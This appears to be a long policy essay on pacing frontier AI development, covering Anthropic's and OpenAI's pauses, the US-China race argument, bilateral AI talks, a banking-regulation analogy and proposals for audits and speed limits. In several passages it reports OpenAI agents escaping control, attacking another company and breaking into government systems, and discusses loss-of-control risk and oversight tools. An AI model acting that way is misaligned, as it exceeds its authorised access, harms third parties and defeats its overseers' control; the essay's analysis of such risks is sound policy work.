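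Lifland rates the 14-day wait more highly. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait applies to each new frontier model, so its effect can build up. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model appears every 140 days. A 14-day wait then takes up a tenth of the cycle. If better AI shortens the cycle to 28 days, the same wait takes up half of it.

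The mathematician Olle Häggström scorns the same promise. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's AI from truly dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. He had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading the second essay he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50.

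Progress did not visibly slow during the year. thezvi finds a huge improvement in OpenAI's perplexity figures between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further improvement in the next internal model. But perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining, and OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, so the figures can't be used to tell whether OpenAI caught up on the work it had stopped. They also come from OpenAI's own collection of code, which outsiders cannot check.

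METR's investigation gives some independent evidence about Anthropic's progress. According to Tech Trenches, METR reported on 5 November that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the old speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would miss as much progress as it once made in three months. However, a few weeks of partial restraint do not return the company to its former pace.

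### The charge of strategic retreat

Critics suspected self-interest before most of these pauses happened. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars in revenue if its competitors paused, because that revenue would continue. This complaint fits what Altman and Amodei are asking others to do better than it fits Anthropic's November delay, since Anthropic's competitors did not pause then. Su Yang, a Chinese journalist, reports in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (2026) that critics think OpenAI wants common limits to gain time for itself.

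A pause may also help a company's accounts. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a model, so Anthropic's delay moves a large cost into the following year. It may also free computers to serve paying customers. But much of a computer's cost remains even when it isn't training a model. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion, so saving money for six weeks seems an unlikely reason to risk falling behind Google.

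The blogger at Tech Trenches sees Amodei's pacing essays as a sales pitch. Amodei published the first ten days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the second eleven days after its shares began trading. The blogger admits to having no proof that the timing was planned. It is also less striking than it sounds, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial announcements that autumn that few dates between the two essays were more than two weeks from one.

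The companies' continued releases are a more serious objection. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Amodei can reply that he never promised to stop, since he wrote in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it also means Anthropic was holding back much less than the word "pause" suggests.

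The pauses were probably more than publicity. OpenAI's two training pauses came with admissions that its models had escaped its control, which no company would want to advertise. Anthropic first disclosed its November delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even the blogger accepts that the delay had some effect.

Anthropic has also moved staff away from making its models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Mathur also reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These figures come from Anthropic, but the transfers are expensive if they are real, and hundreds of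 employees would know if they were not.

Anthropic may have been sincere about the pause, but it also had a commercial interest in better security before it trained a valuable new model. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. In that respect, the delay resembles the Bush administration's removal of nuclear weapons that the navy was already interested in giving up. The delay reduced a danger, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety and profit conflicted.

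### Why weeks are a weak test of years

The harm a pause does to a company probably grows faster than the pause's length. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week pause would halve its lead but leave it with the best product. A six-month pause would put it three months behind, giving customers and staff a reason to leave. So Anthropic's survival of a six-week delay doesn't show that it could survive a year-long one, just as Google's late release of Bard didn't show what would have happened if it had never released a chatbot.

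Rivals also had little time to react. A competitor would need months to exploit Anthropic's delay by finding computers, training a larger model and selling it, and one that wanted to follow would need time to check that the delay was real. Osgood advised a state that went first to continue for a considerable time even if its rival did not respond at once. None of these companies has publicly committed to doing this.

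Public pressure makes the pause an even weaker test. After its agents had attacked another company and reached government websites, OpenAI would have lost trust by carrying on as usual, and might have faced legal consequences. Stopping for a few weeks may have done it less harm than continuing. A pause under those conditions shows that a company will stop when people are watching closely. A long pause would have to continue after public attention faded, while rivals kept releasing new models.

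Anthropic may soon provide a better test. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if the company's progress on security does not satisfy him by January. Anthropic chose the delay before Google released Neon, and its current policy requires it to hold back only when it has a significant lead. If it extends the delay after losing that lead, it will have done more than its policy requires, at a time when restraint puts it at a disadvantage. If it starts on schedule, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the competition had become too close.

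For critics who want a much longer slowdown, competition from China is a problem as well as competition among American companies. Amodei estimates that the leading American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay fits easily within that lead. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States would probably need an agreement with China to slow down for that long.

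## Are the United States and China in the same position as rival firms?

Even if every American AI company agreed to slow down, Chinese developers could continue. The American government has cited rivalry with China as a reason not to restrain its own companies.

### What supporters of a race believe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before they attack it. It rests on four premises:

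1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

The third premise reflects the fear that an authoritarian state would use its advantage to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. He argued that a lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Amodei proposed a similar strategy that year, in which allied democracies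 would advance quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies.

Supporters of racing can accept that AI is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction from 10 to 20 per cent, but lowers the chance of lasting Chinese dominance from 25 to 10 per cent. Racing then adds 10 percentage points to the first risk and takes 15 off the second, so it is worthwhile only if Chinese dominance would be more than two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe. That holds for someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, but not for someone who thinks extinction would be far worse.

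American officials have adopted much of this argument. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

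A government that mainly fears being dominated would welcome a joint halt, while one that wants to dominate would keep going even if its rival stopped. The Action Plan begins by describing a race for global dominance, which sounds more like what Oye calls Deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma. But politicians like to talk about winning, and they may do so even when they fear losing.

Trump's advisers have not agreed on what the United States would gain by winning. David Sacks, his former AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If Krishnan is right, the first premise is false and the two countries are competing for markets and ordinary military advantages. Those gains are worth having, but they could not justify much risk of a catastrophe.

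### Which premises the critics deny

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four premises and argue that racing is still a bad bet. Racing makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control over AI, misuse by whoever wins, and an attack by a state that is about to lose. Technical work on making AI obey its designers addresses only loss of control, and racing leaves less time for that work. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

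They then question the second premise, because a decisive advantage may require a very long lead. In their example, a state whose AI has reached capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one just behind it. They also question the fourth premise, because they do not think a race to AGI has begun. The table shows how the first two steps change the payoffs.

| | Case for racing | After counting the extra risks | After doubting the decisive advantage |
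|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The numbers only rank the outcomes. The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas. In the last, a state gains nothing by racing alone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only if a dominant strategy must be better whatever the rival does. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race.

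Their conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. The effect would have to be fairly large. For example, if there is a 30 per cent chance that China holds back when the United States races, then with the payoffs in the last column, American restraint is the better choice only if it raises that chance above 53 per cent.

There is little direct evidence of such an effect. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it describes the effect that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have in mind. Supporters of racing usually assume instead that China would race whatever the United States did, according to the online essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races*.

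Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose the United States to three risks: China could overtake it, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of AI. War could come from miscalculation, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and both sides might expect to win. A state might also attack to avoid falling permanently behind. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over what looks like harmless research, but they think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

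They also doubt that a lead would improve safety. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government wants to give up some of its lead for safety. In September Trump insisted that the United States was ahead, but he treated the lead as something to protect rather than give up.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, denies the fourth premise most directly. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article, which draws on research he co-wrote, gives examples of OpenAI using the story to seek government help. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was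 a sales pitch. OpenAI also mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

Companies have also used the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America will win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This is a reason to be suspicious of what companies say about the rivalry, but it can be real even if lobbyists exaggerate it.

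### How far behind is China?

Amodei estimates that the leading Chinese models are six to twelve months behind their American counterparts. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says only that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

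These are judgements rather than measurements, and both Amodei and Bessent were defending policies. But the judgements are compatible, because a model is much easier to copy than a chip industry. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model (distillation), or its government can steal the rival's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally at level two or three, and only level five keeps out the most capable states. According to an article in Lawfare, racing ahead therefore often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind.

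Amodei's figure weakens the case for racing, because a lead of less than a year may be too short for a state to dominate anyone. Supporters of racing can answer that once AI improves itself, a lead of a few months could become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state would also be most likely to lose control of its AI during such rapid progress.

The gap in chips affects how well another version of the replaceability argument holds. On 20 November Trump said he would accept selling China no chips, but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If Bessent is right, China will need years to replace the most advanced chips. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build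 its own.

### What is Beijing trying to build?

China's published plans are mostly about using AI, not reaching superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and help the economy cope with an ageing population. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

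China's spending also suggests that it is not racing to build AGI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers were not convinced AGI was close, and that the race to AGI was between American companies.

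But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's modest spending may reflect a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of ambition. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says industry constraints and government policy both push Chinese developers towards efficiency and practical uses. If the constraints eased, the developers' aims might change. China could also have a secret programme outside its public plans, though a very large one would be difficult to hide.

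The critics' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their work overlaps. The Transformer article and The Wire China essay both draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. Rendall and colleagues cite it repeatedly, and two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. The Wire China essay is also more than a year old and predates the evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

Beijing's intentions may matter less than either side assumes. If Chinese companies can match the most advanced American models within a year, China will have dangerous models soon after the United States does, even if its government only wants better factories. American developers would then largely set the pace for both countries, and if they slowed down, they would delay the danger in both. This would not hold if Chinese developers could advance just as fast without anyone to copy.

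### Who would suffer if a developer lost control?

Rendall and colleagues argue that if superintelligent AI escaped human control, it would not matter which country had built it. The few incidents so far give no reason to expect the damage to fall mainly on the loser of a race, since the victims were in the leading country and one of its allies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, and probed American government websites. According to VOA, Australia said an OpenAI agent had also broken into a government health data portal. These incidents were small, so they are weak evidence about a catastrophe.

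The likelihood of such a catastrophe remains uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large threat to human survival or that it posed none.

The United States and China may keep taking a risk even if it threatens them both. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Someone who believes a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction will not stop merely because extinction would also kill Americans.

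However, it gives each state a reason to make its rival more careful. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues want countries to do the same with methods for keeping AI under control, even if they agree on nothing else. But some of those methods may also make AI more useful, so a government might hesitate to share them.

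### How states differ from firms

Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, could ask regulators to restrain every bank, but the United States and China have no government above them. Like the naval powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, they must enforce any agreement themselves. They can do so by threatening sanctions or a return to racing.

States can also keep more secrets than firms can. Anthropic had to tell investors about its delayed training run, but no securities regulator requires a secret government project to make such disclosures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to increase secrecy as each side tries to protect its ideas. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes stopping harder because neither side can be sure the other has stopped.

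A firm that falls behind may go bankrupt, while a state may fear for its survival. Unlike a firm, a state can also stop a rival by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that seems likely to let one state dominate the others. States could start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and use missiles as a last resort.

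Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that threatening to attack a rival's data centres might slow a race for a while, but they see serious problems. If data centres became secure against hackers, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous project was inside. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually let developers do without large, easily targeted data centres. The threat would deter only a government that believed its rival was willing to carry it out.

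In other respects, states are better placed to stop. There are only two leading AI powers, and in Gan's model competition is much weaker with two rivals than with three or four, though each government would have to control its own companies. A country that delays an AI model by six months doesn't lose its population to a rival, the way a fund manager who misses a boom loses clients. States can also bargain over many years and offer trade concessions as part of a deal. But long negotiations depend on steady governments, and Trump's public position changed within eight weeks.

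### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese teams, led by Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, first discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would open a channel for communicating about incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

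China's State Council announced the same measures the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House had said the two leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", so the governments differed publicly even on terminology.

The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If a runaway American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly and credibly that it had not ordered the intrusion. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu says the real questions are how the two sides define an incident and who will be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have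 to make its own companies report serious incidents.

A Chinese commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that the November talks define major risks and set both deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. It also proposed giving more countries a say. Like the exchange of naval information that Grey suggested in 1909, these measures would make each side less afraid of surprises without slowing development.

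The United States and China continued to both cooperate and compete in November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader and vaguer account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The agreement Bessent described limits how armed forces use AI but not how quickly anyone develops it, and he said that it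 would not affect competition. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a machine made a military decision.

On 20 November Trump went further, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". This was a marked change from September, but he gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by Taiwan's UDN, reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. Three days before that date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

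McGuire said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is near enough to hope to catch up. Chan thinks that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If both are right, a narrowing gap would make an agreement harder to reach.

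## Can a common rule do what no firm could do alone?

In 2013, six years after Prince asked regulators to rein in every bank's buyout lending, three American bank regulators tried to do so. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies. According to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, total debt above six times a company's yearly earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) "raises concerns for most industries". A company that earned $100 million a year could therefore borrow about $600 million before bank examiners were likely to object.

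The guidance covered loans that a bank meant to sell as well as those it meant to keep, because a bad loan can still endanger the financial system after the bank has sold it. Banks also had to limit how much they promised to lend before finding buyers, and to plan for "hung" deals, which they could not sell within about 90 days. Citigroup and its rivals had been stuck with such deals in the summer of 2007.

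Regulators had issued guidance on leveraged lending in 2001, but it hadn't stopped the boom. The 2013 version had more force, according to two officials of the LSTA, the trade association for the corporate loan market, whom Ocejo (2026) interviewed for *What the Rescission of the 2013 Leveraged Lending Guidance Means*. Elliot Ganz, the LSTA's head of advocacy, said that examiners enforced the guidance as if it were a rule and allowed very few exceptions. The regulators later added a second test, whether the borrower could repay at least half of the loan within five to seven years. Ganz said a bank effectively could not make a loan that failed either test.

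His colleague Tess Virmani said the guidance pushed some deals out of the banks without stopping them. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, made the loans instead. Ganz said the regulators had known this would happen and accepted it, though perhaps not on the scale that followed. So the rule solved only part of Prince's problem, because a bank that turned down a bad loan no longer had to worry about another bank taking the deal but could still lose it to a fund.

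Moving a loan to a fund can make banks safer even if total risky lending stays the same. But banks lend to the funds, so the risk can come back to the banks, and the regulators told them to count that exposure too.

Virmani argued that the guidance was unnecessary because the loans made outside the banks performed well and the risks it was meant to prevent never materialized. But a successful rule would also have prevented those risks, and the LSTA represents lenders who wanted the guidance gone. Neither official gave a figure for how much lending had moved. Ganz thought the guidance contributed very little to the growth of private credit, so some of those loans would probably have left the banks anyway.

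In December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance, but the Federal Reserve had not done so by February 2026. The LSTA officials attributed the withdrawal to President Trump's orders to cut regulation and to a wish to return to broad principles that let each bank judge its own loans. Congress's audit office had also concluded several years earlier that the guidance was really a rule. The common rule had lasted nearly thirteen years, and two of the three agencies that wrote it could abandon it without a vote in Congress.

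### What the AI developers want

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the American government regulate the most capable AI models like aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block a release. In a November essay he went further, proposing that regulators be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. This matters because a company can speed up its research with a model it never sells.

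He suggests five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.
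- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already has.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

The compulsory wait would be four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a reaction from running out of control. The rule's effect would depend heavily on what counts as "much more capable". A developer could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps, unless the law compared every new model with the last one subject to the wait.

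OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The company wants to limit how far AI can surpass people, and to raise the limits as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model does. Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

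The White House accord is weaker than either proposal. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, keep them from hacking other systems, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would provide further oversight. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an article by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as one page long. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, but they did agree to meet regularly to develop standards.

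| | White House accord | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would set the limits | Nobody, since the accord has no limit on speed | AI companies, by agreement | A government agency, under a law |
| What would hold up a new model | Nothing | Unproven safeguards at a capability threshold | Inadequate safety, or the 60- to 90-day wait |
| Who would check | An outside auditor for each company | Not specified | An agency or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
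| What would happen to a company that broke the rules | No penalty | Not specified | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |

Gan's model suggests why a limit on speed matters, though its figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. If audits led all three companies in the race to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. The companies would respond by racing faster, raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same share for safety and the best common limit on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

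No government is likely to impose a limit that strict, since it would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 in the main version of the model. In the same model, a common rule that could delay the companies by no more than a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. If one company cut its research almost to nothing while its rivals carried on, the chance would fall only to 57 per cent.

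### May competitors agree to slow down?

Prince blamed antitrust law for keeping banks from agreeing on tighter terms, and it also constrains AI developers. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

Some agreements between rivals are easier to defend under antitrust law than others. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards. This means officials and courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. A shared test of whether people can monitor a model looks like a standard, while a promise by the leading developers not to train anything new before the summer looks more like an agreement to withhold a better product.

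Gan thinks the law should distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A company that uses less of its computing power for research can use more to serve customers, though customers will wait longer for better models. Gan acknowledges that this doesn't show that customers would gain or that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Gan, citing Crowell & Moring, says that even the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

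If Congress sets the limit, most of this difficulty disappears, because companies don't have to agree with one another to slow down when they are obeying a law. This gives Amodei's proposal an advantage over OpenAI's, which relies on an agreement among developers. But Congress may take years to act. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime. Antitrust law is most likely to be an obstacle during that period.

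### Could anyone check?

A company that secretly broke a common speed limit could gain a great deal. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of them had to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, a developer that cheated could gain up to three months, which might be as much as the leader's entire lead. A navy could not have broken the Washington treaty so quickly or so secretly.

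Amodei would rely on embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. An evaluator with access to a company's computer records could see when a training run began and what a new model was working on. Deciding whether that work was allowed would be harder. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day wait, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. A project to help a model find its own mistakes, for example, could easily count as both.

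Bank supervision is also a mixed precedent, because by the time the Federal Reserve complained to Citigroup's board about growth and risk, the bank had already suffered huge losses.

Many of the tools for checking AI companies don't exist yet. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says the missing pieces include methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of how far AI is improving itself, and a supply of certified assessors. It expects these to take several years to develop. If the 60- to 90-day wait became law next year, inspectors could probably check the dates long before they could reliably judge whether a model had passed a dangerous threshold.

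According to Diario TI, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could lead developers to rely more on those techniques, much as the limits on battleships led navies to build more cruisers. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations as well, which would help if they measured what perplexity misses.

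Written reports are easier to require, but companies can also game them more easily. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. He doubts that a law could specify risk reports tightly enough to make them hard for a determined company to get around.

One answer is to keep companies from relying only on auditors they choose. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes that companies choose some accredited verifiers but also undergo government examinations and government-assigned audits. Every three months, and whenever something important changed, they would have to disclose how far they had automated their own AI research. Officials could then track this automation, which the proposed wait is meant to slow.

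The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license independent organisations to verify what large developers do. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, Congress's audit office would report each year on whether these organisations had stayed independent. Developers would have to report certain incidents, including a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours even if nobody had been harmed. The writer, who is not a lawyer, thinks this would cover any escape from a test environment. Governments would then learn of an escape within days, but reporting alone would not slow any developer down.

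### Where would the work go?

After 2013, a borrower that a bank turned away could go to a private credit fund. Dangerous AI research could also move to companies or countries that a rule doesn't cover, and this might do more harm than moving a loan. A bank that stops making bad loans avoids the losses on them, but slowing down doesn't protect an AI company if a rival's system escapes and attacks everyone's computers.

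A frontier AI company is harder to set up than a lending fund because it needs a huge supply of advanced chips as well as money and skilled staff. A small American company would therefore struggle to take over the work of a large one that had to slow down. But the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall, so a rule that covers every developer that could build one today may miss some in a few years. Anthropic has therefore proposed reviewing the criteria for coverage at least once a year.

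Foreign developers are a bigger gap, because an American law could not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying in June that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to agree. Amodei would combine the law with tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's use of foreign data centres, so that a slowdown did not give China the lead.

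American developers may not have much lead to spare. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading ones are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose an American company released two much better models in a year and waited 90 days after each. If each day of waiting delayed its progress by a day, it would lose six months, which could be its whole lead. The lead would probably shrink by less, because research continues during the wait and Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, which would leave room for a stricter rule.

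### Rules that only large companies can afford

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bends the rules to its advantage. Large companies can do this by asking for requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Albergotti (2025) replies in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei aren't faking their concern. That may well be true, but a sincere company can still ask for a rule that protects it from competition.

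Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's November proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks regulation suited to companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep new competitors out.

The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. It points out that American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, and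 that rules based on a model's technical features can quickly become outdated.

An exemption protects a start-up only while it stays small. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. A company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a company earning $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent. The rule would make it harder to challenge the largest companies, even though most start-ups would be exempt. A fee that grew with revenue could pay for the government's tests and reduce this gap, but each company would still have to pay its own security and compliance staff.

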